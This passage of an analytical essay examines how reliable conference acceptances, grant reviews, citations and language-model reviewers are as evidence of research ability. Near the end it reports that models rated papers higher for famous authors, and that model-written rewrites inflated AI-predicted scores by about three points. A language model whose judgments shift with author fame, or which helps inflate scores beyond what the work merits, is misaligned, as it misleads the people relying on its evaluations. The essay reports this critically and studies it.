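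An acceptance can be a much weaker sign of ability when author position is ignored. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, authors with at least one past acceptance, in any position, were ahead of authors with none by only 0.07 to 0.13 standard deviations in average ability, depending on how strongly ability affects paper quality. If ability and quality correlate at 0.5, people whose one paper as lead author was accepted are on average about 0.65 standard deviations higher in ability than those whose one paper as lead author was rejected.

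Some of that contrast arises because the simulation picks co-authors by how much they publish, not by how able they are, so an acceptance is no evidence of a co-author's ability. Real researchers choose their collaborators more carefully, so the real gap is probably wider than 0.13, but an acceptance in the middle of an author list is still much weaker evidence than one at the front.

#### Shared laboratories and topics

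When a candidate wrote all their papers in one laboratory, the reliability calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula reflects everything those papers have in common, including the supervisor's judgement, the lab's computers and the popularity of the lab's subject. If the candidate's acceptances correlate at 0.1 and half of that correlation comes from the lab, ten papers have a reliability of 0.53, but only 0.26 of it reflects the candidate. Adding more papers from the same lab never raises the candidate's part above 0.5.

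The lab's effect on acceptances matters because the candidate is about to leave the lab. Comparing candidates from the same group would remove most of this effect. So would looking at a paper the candidate wrote elsewhere, which is better evidence about the candidate than another paper with the same supervisor.

A candidate's later success doesn't show how much of their earlier record was their own doing. *Individual and gender inequality in computer science* (Lietz, Jadidi and colleagues, 2023) followed about 300,000 computer scientists who began publishing between 1970 and 2000. It found that early achievements bring further advantages, a pattern called the Matthew effect, and that this effect grew stronger over the decades. If an early acceptance helps someone get a better position, and that position helps them publish, early acceptances will predict later success even if the committee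 chose papers at random.

### How acceptances compare with other ways to hire

An employer who gives acceptances less weight has to rely more on other evidence. Psychologists have spent decades measuring the validity of different selection methods, usually as a correlation with job performance.

The figures most people cite came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that many of them were much too high. The error was in the correction for range restriction, the same effect that shrinks the correlation between review scores and citations among accepted papers. Researchers had used studies that tested applicants and followed them after hiring to estimate how much hiring narrows the range of scores. They then applied the same large correction to every study.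 But in about 80% of studies, the people tested already had the job and had not been hired on the basis of that test, so their range of scores was hardly restricted.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare the old and new estimates in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The last column below gives the validity that a method should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

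| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same planned questions about the job. This is now the best single method on the list, with more than twice the validity of an unstructured interview, which is closer to a conversation. Methods that use the content of the job do better on average than tests of general traits such as ability or personality.

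The new figures are open to dispute. Sackett and colleagues made corrections only where they had a sound basis for them, so some of their estimates may be too low. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, a published commentary by Hough and Oswald, focuses on how well a predictor matches the aspect of performance it is meant to predict. A single average for overall performance can hide that match. But Sackett and colleagues report that many practitioners were relieved by the new figures, because they had never been able to reproduce the old values in their own companies.

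#### Where a publication record would fit

The list has no entry for conference acceptances, so any comparison is speculative. The middle row of the earlier table gives a reliability of 0.21 for three papers, which means that their acceptance rate can correlate with the author's ability at no more than √0.21, or 0.46. Ten papers raise this limit to 0.69. Ability here means the ability to write papers that reviewers like. If it correlated with job performance at 0.5, which is purely a guess, the record would have a validity of about 0.23 for three papers and 0.34 for ten. A short record would then be slightly better than an unstructured interview, and a long one about as good as a work sample. Hidden submissions and shared authorship would lower both validities.

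The general figures may not apply to researchers. They are averages over many kinds of jobs, and even the structured interview's validity varies a good deal between settings. A research group may also depend on one or two exceptional results, and a method that predicts ordinary performance well might miss the people who produce them. Job knowledge tests and work samples don't suit beginners who will learn the skills after they are hired, as most doctoral applicants will.

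Samples of a candidate's work are probably still a better guide than general impressions. A paper is a sample of research, though a team produced it over months with help, and an acceptance is someone else's one-word grade of it. This favours looking at the work itself, or setting a small research task and discussing it with each candidate under the same conditions.

References are harder to compare with other hiring methods, because Sackett and colleagues give no validity for them. In principle, an employer can learn things from a good letter that aren't on a CV, including who had the idea and how the candidate reacts when an experiment fails. But candidates choose their referees, and an employer who gives weight to both a NeurIPS paper and a letter praising it may be counting the luck of its acceptance twice.

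#### The prestige of the university

A busy committee that stops counting papers could easily judge candidates by their university instead, but Sackett and colleagues give no figure for that either. Prestige carries some information about candidates if good departments select good students. But it partly reflects the place rather than the person, just as a paper partly reflects the lab that produced it. Lietz and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists became more productive after moving to more prestigious jobs. They also say that academic networks reproduce departmental prestige, so people who start near the centre of a field find it easier to stay there. If so, a department that hires by prestige will see its hires succeed, but their success will be little evidence that it chose well.

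Prestige and acceptance are also correlated. Zhao and colleagues sorted the institutions of ICLR 2026 authors into ten tiers and compared the tiers with the papers' ratings. Among papers with no arXiv preprint before the decisions, which they treated as effectively anonymous, each step up in the authors' average tier went with a rating 0.050 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference was 0.071 points among papers with a preprint online before the reviews began, whose authors reviewers could identify.

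Over the whole range of tiers, the advantage is about 0.45 points for the anonymous papers and 0.64 for the others. Most of it therefore existed even when reviewers couldn't easily identify the authors, which suggests better papers, better presentation or more fashionable topics. The remaining 0.19 points may be favouritism, though authors who post early could also differ in other ways. When Zhao and colleagues used only the first author's institution, the difference between the two groups of papers was small enough to be due to chance.

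Area chairs may add little to any effect of author identity on acceptance. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,313 borderline ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022 and found only weak evidence that information about the authors was associated with the final decision.

A famous university and a NeurIPS paper on a candidate's CV are overlapping evidence, so an employer learns less from the pair than from two independent points in the candidate's favour. An acceptance may tell the employer more when the candidate comes from an obscure department, because the employer expected less and the paper probably had less help.

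### Reading the papers

Raffel believes the only meaningful way to judge researchers is to "read their papers and judge for yourself". A reader can learn things that an acceptance doesn't show, such as whether the candidate asks good questions, and can judge the work by what the job requires. Discussing the paper with the candidate is also a quick way to find out whether they understood it.

But one reader's score, with a reliability of about 0.32, is only about as informative about a paper's quality as the committee's decision. Suppose an employer has three papers by a candidate and finds an independent reader for each. If ability and paper quality correlate at 0.5, combining the readers' scores with the three conference decisions raises the reliability of the record from 0.21 to about 0.29. More careful readers would raise it further, but even perfect readers could not raise it above 0.5.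 The gain is smaller if one person reads all three papers, because that person's tastes affect every score.

Reading a candidate's papers helps an employer mostly because the employer can ask different questions from a reviewer. An employer who reads them only to decide whether they are good enough for NeurIPS repeats the committee's work with fewer people.

Reading papers carefully also takes a lot of time. If 200 people apply with three papers each, and each paper takes three hours, reading them all once would take 1,800 hours, most of a working year. Having two people read two papers by each of 20 shortlisted candidates would take 240 hours. An employer can spare that much time to fill a permanent post, but not an internship.

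Language models could do much of the reading, but their ratings can depend on the author's fame. Zhao and colleagues gave five models the same 600 ICLR submissions with different descriptions of the author. Four of the models rated the papers 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a famous researcher with more than 100,000 citations rather than a less established one. An employer who uses a model to read candidates' work should remove names and affiliations first, and the same precaution would probably help human readers.

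### What an employer could do

An employer with many applicants can reasonably use acceptances as a first screen, as long as some places on the shortlist go to people without any. Otherwise the screen will exclude everyone who never had the chance to submit. After that, the record should be one weighted input among several. If a three-paper record has a validity of 0.23, a structured interview has 0.42 and the two correlate at 0.2, the best weighted combination reaches about 0.45. The record adds little to a good interview, but it takes almost no time to check. Sackett and colleagues also found that combining methods helps. The average validity across all the combinations of five common methods they tried, including each method alone, was 0.47, higher than that of any single method in the table.

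An acceptance record should carry more weight the more submissions it is based on. A doctoral applicant's record of three papers deserves little weight, while a professor's record of thirty deserves much more.

Employers also need a way to tell which differences in counts to ignore. If two equally able people each submitted the same number of papers once, at a 25% chance, the standard deviation of the gap between their counts is about

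√(0.75 × the two counts added together).

For candidates with three and five acceptances, the typical effect of luck on the gap is √6, or about 2.4, which is larger than the actual gap of two. For candidates with two and ten, it is 3, so the gap of eight deserves attention, though one candidate may have submitted more papers. Candidates being compared should also be at the same career stage. Lietz and colleagues note that the difference between men's and women's publication counts almost disappears in studies that compare people of the same career age.

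Employers could get some of the missing information by asking candidates how many papers they have completed, including rejected ones, and what they did on each. Candidates might lie, especially if rejections counted against them. Asking for the two papers they consider their best avoids this problem. It also leaves less to read and reduces the advantage of having many papers, although someone with ten still has more to choose from.

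Employers have some reason to trust candidates' choices of papers. Su and colleagues found that authors' favourites among their accepted papers attracted more citations. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, when authors submitted only their two favourite papers, the ones they held back were worse on average by about 0.45 standard deviations. That result assumes that authors judge their own papers more accurately than reviewers do, and it would be weaker if candidates chose the papers they expected the employer to like.

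An employer can save careful reading for candidates near the cutoff. Two people should read each paper without seeing who wrote it or where it appeared, and write down their opinions before discussing it. If they disagree, a third reading or a conversation with the candidate about the disputed point will probably help more than another look at the publication list.

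## Acceptance as a basis for funding

Unlike an employer, a funder usually chooses a project as well as a person, and the project hasn't happened yet. Applicants list past acceptances as a track record and may promise papers at particular conferences as the project's results. When the money runs out, they can point to acceptances as proof that they spent it well. Arbuzov and colleagues say that funders read an ICLR acceptance as evidence about the work, but they don't document how much weight any funder gives it.

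The first use resembles hiring, and short records are just as unreliable here. The third risks ending strong projects. Suppose a project produces two papers and submits each of them once before the grant ends. If the papers are strong and each has a 50% chance of acceptance, the project has no acceptance a quarter of the time. If they are weak and each has a 15% chance, it has none 72% of the time. A funder who renews only projects with an acceptance would therefore screen out most weak projects, but would also end a quarter of the strong ones. Results from the last few months of a grant can't lead to a NeurIPS acceptance before it ends, because the conference takes twenty weeks to decide.

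Promising acceptances in advance has the different drawback of rewarding applicants for choosing work that reviewers already like. A project that convincingly shows that a popular idea fails could be worth its cost but never get a paper into a top conference.

Funders have to predict how proposed research will turn out, whereas conference reviewers judge work that is already finished. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, asks reviewers to rate each proposal's overall impact, along with its significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment. Past acceptances are mainly evidence about the investigator. They don't show whether the new question matters or whether the proposed method could answer it. They also don't show how much difference the grant would make, since an applicant with ten acceptances may be able to get the money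 elsewhere.

### How well grant reviewers agree

A funder can instead ask its own reviewers to judge the proposal. Most of the evidence on how well they do this comes from medicine.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about which applications were better. Reviewers also converted strengths and weaknesses into numbers differently, so two people who found the same faults could give different ratings.

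Discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. Carnes and Pier (2017) report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. The same pattern seems to appear in the NeurIPS and ICLR ratings.

*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) objects that the NIH had funded all 25 of those applications, which places them in roughly the top 18%. Measured agreement between reviewers is lower when all the proposals are good, because the proposals differ less in quality (range restriction again). The estimate of zero also came from only 83 ratings, and its 95% confidence interval extended to 0.14.

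Erosheva and colleagues then looked at applications of every quality:

| Applications | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of three reviewers' average |
|---|---|---|
| 2,076 to the NIH | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 72 reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences | 0.37 | 0.64 |

When they kept only the top three-quarters or so of either set, the estimates fell almost to zero.

That drop probably exaggerates the effect of a narrow range. Erosheva and colleagues picked the top applications using the same ratings whose agreement they then measured, which brings the applications' averages closer together but leaves the reviewers of each application as far apart as before. Pier and colleagues instead had new reviewers rate applications that an earlier panel had picked. If scores follow bell curves, a single new reviewer's ratings of the top 18% should have a reliability of about 0.1 to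 0.2, depending on how accurately the earlier panel chose. So the narrow range explains much of the lack of agreement, but perhaps not all.

A larger experiment also found low reliability. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. The NIH had turned down half of the versions they reviewed, so the range of quality was wider than in Pier and colleagues' experiment. Three reviewers' ratings of overall impact had a reliability of only 0.2, and it would take twelve reviewers to reach 0.5.

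The sample still lacked truly weak proposals, because all 48 projects eventually won funding. The researchers had also replaced the applicants' names with invented ones. Real NIH reviewers know who is applying, and a shared opinion of famous applicants could make them agree more without making them judge the proposals any better.

Reviewers in this experiment agreed most about the investigator, with a reliability of about 0.3 for three reviewers. Forscher and colleagues speculate that reviewers count publications and past grants, which is easy to do consistently but not necessarily valid. If so, a panel that based its scores on acceptances would look more reliable, but its decisions would also reflect any luck in those acceptances.

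*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers fields beyond medicine. It started from 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Depending on the funder, reliability was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of an application's reviews. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

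Recruiting reviewers who better match the subject may not reduce disagreement much. In the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed about 15% more than panel members did. Experts may find more to disagree about, or funders may send them the hardest applications. Disagreement was about 6% lower where reviewers had to study an application in depth, so effort may matter more than expertise.

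One European programme seems to have done much better. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts who assessed the EU's research fellowships and training grants, and suggests that the proposals' high quality may be part of the reason. But reviewers can give an application similar scores without producing a reliable ranking. The Norwegian funder whose reviewers differed least also had the lowest reliability for a single review, because its applications all received similar scores.

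Overall, grant reviewers are about as consistent as the 2021 NeurIPS committees. Funders are often more selective, though, which makes their decisions less repeatable. If scores had a reliability of 0.61 and followed a bell curve, two panels that each funded 10% of applications would share only about 40% of their choices.

Reviewers agree least about the applications most likely to be funded. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for poorer applications and 33–35% for the top ones. As at NeurIPS, this gap is partly a statistical effect of how few applications meet the standard.

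### Whether the scores predict results

The main evidence on validity comes from more than 130,000 of the NIH's standard research grants (R01s), awarded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH ranks applications by percentile, with 0 as the best. Two economists compared grants from the same field and year and found that papers from a grant ranked ten percentile points worse received about 20% fewer citations. Among applicants with similar publication records, the difference was about 15%, and it hardly changed after also adjusting for earlier grants, career stage and institution.

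About three-quarters of the scores' predictive power therefore came from information that was not on the applicant's CV. This is good evidence that a panel can add useful information to a list of publications, at least when citations are the goal.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They analyzed only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A grant drawn at random from the more-cited half would have a better score than one drawn from the less-cited half only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

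The two conclusions are compatible, because a score can be nearly useless for predicting one grant's outcome and still matter across thousands of grants. In Fang and colleagues' own analysis, a score ten points better was associated with 96 more citations, when the median grant had about 128. But they didn't adjust that figure for field or year. They point out that citations became more common over the same decades in which the NIH became more selective, which may explain some of the link.

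Explaining 1% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, almost exactly the correlation between review scores and citations among papers accepted at recent NeurIPS conferences. Grant panels therefore don't seem to be better than conference reviewers at ranking work that is already good, although their job is harder because they have to predict results that don't exist yet.

### How early luck compounds

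An early grant can help a researcher win later ones, so the effects of luck in the first decision may last. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared recent PhDs who scored just above the funding threshold of a €2 billion grant programme in the Netherlands with those who scored just below it. The two groups should have been about equally good, but over the next eight years the narrow winners accumulated more than twice as much research funding (€180,000).

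*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) attributes this gap partly to winners having more resources for writing further applications, and partly to losers giving up. A British study of early-career medical grants, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026), also found that winning a grant led to more research income later. It found no other difference in academic output across the whole sample, but women who won gained more citations and influence than women who didn't.

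*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) seems to have found the opposite. It followed 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an R01 grant and 623 who narrowly missed one. The two groups had been indistinguishable on eleven measures, including past publications and citations. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners'.

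These results are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes in different people. Bol and colleagues measured funding, while Wang and colleagues measured the success of each paper, and only for scientists who stayed in the NIH system. They estimate that a near miss gave a junior scientist an extra 12.6% chance of leaving that system permanently. A setback can end some careers while the average paper from the scientists who remain gets better.

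Failure may have improved the people who stayed, or it may only have driven others out. If it improved nobody and drove out an extra eighth of the group, the success rate would rise only from 13.3% to about 15%, even if none of those who left would ever have written a highly cited paper. Wang and colleagues checked this more carefully by removing weak performers from the winners until both groups had the same dropout rate. The near-miss group still did better, and they conclude that the setback itself probably helped.

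That check may not be enough, because the two groups can lose different kinds of people as well as different numbers. Researchers later repeated both comparisons with 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Unfunded applicants near the threshold again did better on citations when the comparison was limited to people who applied again, but not when it included everyone. The most likely explanation is that unfunded people tend to reapply only if their work is going well.

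In the same data, early funding seems to compound less than it did in the Netherlands. Of all early applicants, 26% of those who had been funded won a later grant, compared with 15% of the others. Among applicants near the funding threshold, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap that could be chance, although a model of the whole group found that early funding helps. The earlier winners' advantage came mostly from applying more often, and their review scores weren't clearly higher the second time.

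In the University of Amsterdam's *inequality in science funding* (2018), Bol proposes that funders encourage applicants who narrowly missed a grant to apply again. He also asks whether funders should treat earlier funding as a sign of merit. A lucky conference acceptance may have decided the first grant, so a later funder shouldn't give full credit for both the acceptance and the grant.

### Drawing lots

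If reviewers can recognise weak applications but can barely rank the good ones, a funder could leave part of the choice to chance. A partial lottery has three steps:

1. Reviewers screen out applications that are unsound or clearly too weak.
2. The funder pays for the few that stand out.
3. It draws lots among the rest until the money runs out.

Some versions skip the second step. Pier and her co-authors would eliminate the weaker proposals and choose among the rest at random, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% and the NIH choose among them by lot or by its own priorities. Fang and Casadevall argue at more length in *Research Funding* that the NIH can't tell by its present method which good applications deserve priority.

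The bell-curve model gives a rough estimate of how much a draw would lower the quality of the funded projects. Suppose 100 people apply, there is money for 15, and the average score has a reliability of 0.61. The table shows the average shared quality of the funded projects, in standard deviations above the average application.

| How the funder chooses 15 projects | Average shared quality |
|---|---|
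| Top 15 by score | 1.21 |
| Top 10 by score, then 5 drawn from the next 10 | 1.19 |
| Top 5 by score, then 10 drawn from the next 25 | 1.05 |
| 15 drawn from the top 30 | 0.91 |
| 15 drawn from all 100 | 0 |

In this model, a narrow lottery makes the selection almost no worse, while a wide one loses a quarter of what the reviewers achieved. A lottery never improves the selection, because even a noisy score is worth using, so it is worthwhile only if it saves resources or prevents some other problem.

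A partial lottery could save reviewers time, because they would only have to sort applications into three groups instead of debating their exact ranks. It could also reduce bias. If reviewers slightly prefer fashionable subjects or famous universities, a draw gives the less favoured applications in the middle group an equal chance. But it can't help applications that the same reviewers have already screened out, so a biased screen could undo much of the benefit. Forscher and colleagues also cite simulations in which random allocation speeds up discovery by funding work that reviewers would have missed, but such results depend on how much good work the simulated reviewers miss.

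A draw might also attract more borderline applicants, as noisy reviewing does in Bergstrom and Gross's model. If later funders treat a grant won by lot as a distinction, luck will still compound, just as it does after a lucky review. The funder could avoid this by publishing which grants it awarded by lot, although the winners might object.

Fang and colleagues note that the Health Research Council of New Zealand had already begun using a lottery for its Explorer Grants. This shows that a public funder can run a lottery, but not whether the resulting research is better or worse.

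Lotteries make it easier to find out what grants achieve, because the winners and losers differ only by chance. A funder could follow both groups and see what the money changed, without the uncertainties of studies that compare people near a threshold. It would need about 200 winners and 200 losers to detect a rise from 80% to 90% in the share of applicants still doing research five years later. A scheme that draws ten winners a year would take twenty years to reach 200, so several funders would have to pool their results.

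### Funding AI safety research

AI safety, the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm, is unusual because much of its funding bypasses academic review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field with its own training programmes, donors and places to publish. The field's best-known funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

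Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money available. Funders, researchers and company staff often live and work near each other, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and many are friends or partners. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that choosing someone familiar is "just so much easier", because a stranger has to be checked first.

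Altair was recruiting for a team, not awarding grants. The article gives good evidence of close ties but little evidence of how particular funding decisions were made, so it doesn't show that funders prefer their friends to better applicants.

Personal knowledge, like a good letter of reference, can give a funder information that an acceptance doesn't. But opinions in a small circle aren't independent. Three recommendations from people who talk every week may amount to one opinion. If the whole circle overrates a line of research, its members will agree about which projects to fund, and their decisions will have little noise but a strong bias. One acceptance from strangers could then be more informative than a fourth recommendation, even though the strangers are less reliable.

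#### The argument over publishing

In a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers share their work, David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, argued for academic publishing. He had been urging researchers outside universities to write proper papers and submit them to machine learning conferences. According to the publication Transformer, they replied that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

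Krueger answered that they were overlooking people they had never met, some of whom had useful expertise, at a time when other machine learning researchers were becoming interested in safety. He added, more cynically, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone who wants to enter their area has to come to them first. If nobody has a reason to make the effort to publish, funders could provide one by making grants depend on work that outsiders can read and assess.

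Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, disagreed. Writing for a conference takes time from research, and Byrnes thought it could halve some people's useful work or change what they chose to work on. Byrnes had reached plenty of neuroscientists through blog posts and conversations without publishing any papers in the field. Researchers in computer science departments were already writing for academic readers, so that work would continue without pressure from funders. Academic incentives also distort research, for instance by rewarding people for splitting one result into several papers.

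Others replied that Byrnes was unusually good at finding readers, and that forum posts often repeat existing work or contain gaps that a reviewer would notice. They also argued that researchers weigh what they personally gain and lose by writing a paper, whereas most of the benefit of a clear paper goes to other people. This is the best reason for a funder to get involved. It doesn't settle how much publishing is enough, because the research that people give up to write papers would have benefited others too.

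Speed also matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time in this field.

Both sides have a point, and they disagree much less if a funder treats writing a readable paper and getting it accepted as separate things. Krueger's argument is mainly about letting strangers understand and criticise the work. A preprint mostly allows that without the wait for acceptance, though authors still have to write it. Acceptance adds an independent verdict, which a funder can also buy directly. Going by Erosheva and colleagues' figures for NIH applications, three independent reviewers would be about as reliable as a NeurIPS committee. A funder could pay three machine learning researchers from outside its circle to read an applicant's best piece of work, and have their opinions within a couple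 of weeks. They could also say whether the applicant's next project is worth funding, which conference reviewers can't.

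## Other ways to judge papers, and the case for keeping peer review

The main argument for continuing to use acceptances is that the alternatives could be worse. People who give acceptance less weight have to rely more on something else, such as citation counts, online attention or a language model's opinion, and any of these could be noisier, more biased or easier to manipulate.

On its own, the argument would justify keeping any established measure, however bad. But it does show that critics need to say what should replace acceptance, and some replacements are much better than others.

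### Citations and online attention

Looking up a paper's citations is free, and two people will get almost the same number. But citations arrive too late for many decisions. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 26,707 papers from recent ICLR and NeurIPS conferences. They averaged 2.07 "influential" citations, a Semantic Scholar count meant to exclude passing mentions. A few popular papers pull that average up, so a student who applies with a year-old paper will often have too few to compare.

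Zhao and colleagues mention that citations also depend on factors other than merit, such as how many people work on a topic, when the paper came out and how heavily people promoted it on social media. At ICLR, papers from leading institutions collect more citations than other papers with the same review scores. An employer who used citations instead of acceptances would remove some of the luck in which reviewers a paper gets, but would give candidates from famous labs a greater advantage.

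The one clear advantage of online attention is that it arrives within days. Wilder writes in *What's next for machine learning peer review?* that trying to go viral on X is currently the practical alternative to relying on a conference for visibility. But online attention is probably the easiest measure to manipulate, since friends can promote one another's papers and anyone can open fake accounts.

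In *Publishing Without Journals*, Lorig (2026) proposes replacing journals with an open archive where approved readers comment and vote on papers. Lorig concedes that famous authors, well-connected labs and fashionable topics attract readers regardless of quality, and that voting would amplify this advantage. The claim is somewhat credible because it counts against Lorig's own proposal, but Lorig doesn't measure how much a large following helps a paper.

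Most papers attract hardly any public discussion. Lorig cites a study of all the preprints posted in 2020 on bioRxiv and medRxiv, two servers for biology and medicine, that found only about 7% received a comment over roughly seven months. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about a paper from a lack of comments. By contrast, nearly every paper that goes through NeurIPS review gets at least three readers, regardless of who wrote it.

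#### Predicting citations instead of waiting for them

Because citations take time to accumulate, Zhao and colleagues tried to predict them from a paper's text. A language model scored each paper on more than 60 criteria, and a statistical model turned the scores into a predicted citation count for the paper's first year. The system then revised the criteria and repeated the process. Its best predictions were off by a little under two citations on average, compared with about 5.0 for predictions from human reviewers' scores and 5.3 for predicting the average for every paper.

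These numbers are hard to reconcile with the dataset. When counts can't be negative, always guessing their average gives a mean error of at most twice that average, which would be about 4.1 here. Perhaps the test papers had more citations than the rest. The models' training data may also have included information about the most successful papers, which would make the predictions look better than they would be for new work.

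Authors could also raise the prediction without doing better research. Zhao and colleagues told a model to rewrite papers to improve their scores without changing the results. Papers that reviewers had clearly rejected gained about three points on a ten-point scale. Some of the gain was real, since most readers preferred the new version for 79% of the 364 papers they compared. But the score an employer saw would partly depend on whether the candidate had used the tool.

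### What hiding names protects

Anonymous review lets unknown authors have their papers judged by people who don't know who wrote them. WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, tested this in 2017 by showing the authors' names to some reviewers and hiding them from others. Lorig reports that reviewers who saw the names favoured papers by famous authors and from prestigious institutions significantly more than reviewers who didn't. They were also keener to review such papers. Both groups judged the same papers, so the quality of the famous authors' work can't explain the difference.

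An anonymous verdict is more useful to an employer even if it is slightly less accurate by itself. Famous authors may write better papers on average, so seeing the names could have made the first group's verdicts more accurate. But the employer already knows the candidate's university and supervisor, and would count that information twice if the reviewers had used it too.

An older experiment had a more dramatic result but is harder to interpret. In 1982, Peters and Ceci reported resubmitting twelve published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, after replacing the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented, obscure ones. Editors or reviewers recognised three of the articles, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine.

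Either prestige or noise in reviewing may explain these rejections. If a second review reversed half of all acceptances, as at NeurIPS, at least eight of the nine articles would be rejected by chance only 2% of the time. If it reversed three-quarters, which is possible at a very selective journal, that would happen 30% of the time. To separate the two explanations, the experiment needed a second group of articles, resubmitted with their original affiliations.

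Authors can weaken this protection by posting preprints under their own names. At ICLR 2026, more prestigious authors received slightly higher ratings when reviewers could have identified them online, though favouritism may not be the reason. Even so, citations and social media offer unknown authors no such protection.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model is by far the cheapest reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, the 2026 meeting of a large AI conference. The organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in stages, could run code and search the web, and criticised its own draft. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 per paper.

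Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews. They rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage was in spotting technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised a concern a person would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have noticed.

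People chose whether to answer, and they could like a review without finding it accurate. The AI reviews also gave no scores or recommendations, so the trial couldn't test whether a model would make better decisions.

#### How consistent they are

Zhao and colleagues did test decisions, by having language models compare papers in pairs. They turned 20,000 comparisons into a ranking, using a rating system like the one for chess players, and counted the top quarter as accepted. Many pairs of these artificial committees disagreed on a smaller share of papers than the NeurIPS committees did (23% and 25.9%), especially when both used the same model or models from the same company.

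The comparison with human committees favours the models because each of the roughly 2,700 test papers was compared about fifteen times, while a human committee averaged over only three or four reviewers. Some pairs of models from different companies disagreed more than two random selections would. The models, OpenAI's o1 and o3 and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, are well behind current ones.

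If a model's scores are consistent across runs but differ from those of another company's model, some of that consistency must come from the model's own biases. Suppose a model's score is the sum of a paper's quality, the model's fixed bias for or against that paper, and a small random error, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.1. Suppose also that human reviewers share no biases and each have a random error with a variance of 2.45, the figure Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to the 2014 NeurIPS experiment.

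| Who judges the paper | Correlation between two such verdicts | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Model, one run | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Model, average of ten runs | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| Three people | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Ten people | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The model is far more reliable than three people but slightly less valid. Running it ten times hardly helps because every run has the same taste, whereas the differences in ten people's tastes partly cancel out. The size of the model's taste is invented, and real reviewers share some preferences, so the example shows only that high consistency can accompany worse judgment.

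Some evidence suggests that models share preferences. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) studied 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026 and found that fully AI-written reviews of different papers were unusually alike, which it calls a "hivemind" effect. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that language models scored papers written by language models above human-written papers on the same topic, a preference that human reviewers did not share. A conference that relied on such reviewers would give authors a reason to let a model write the paper.

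#### How well they match people, and whether authors can game them

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) compared six models with human reviewers on 984 papers from the reviewing system shared by the main natural language processing conferences. Averaged over five sets of instructions, the models' scores correlated with human scores at between 0.17 and 0.28. The correlation between two human reviewers of the same paper was 0.26. By this measure, the models did about as well as another human reviewer, but the measure overstates their agreement with people because it uses whichever human score was closest to each model's score.

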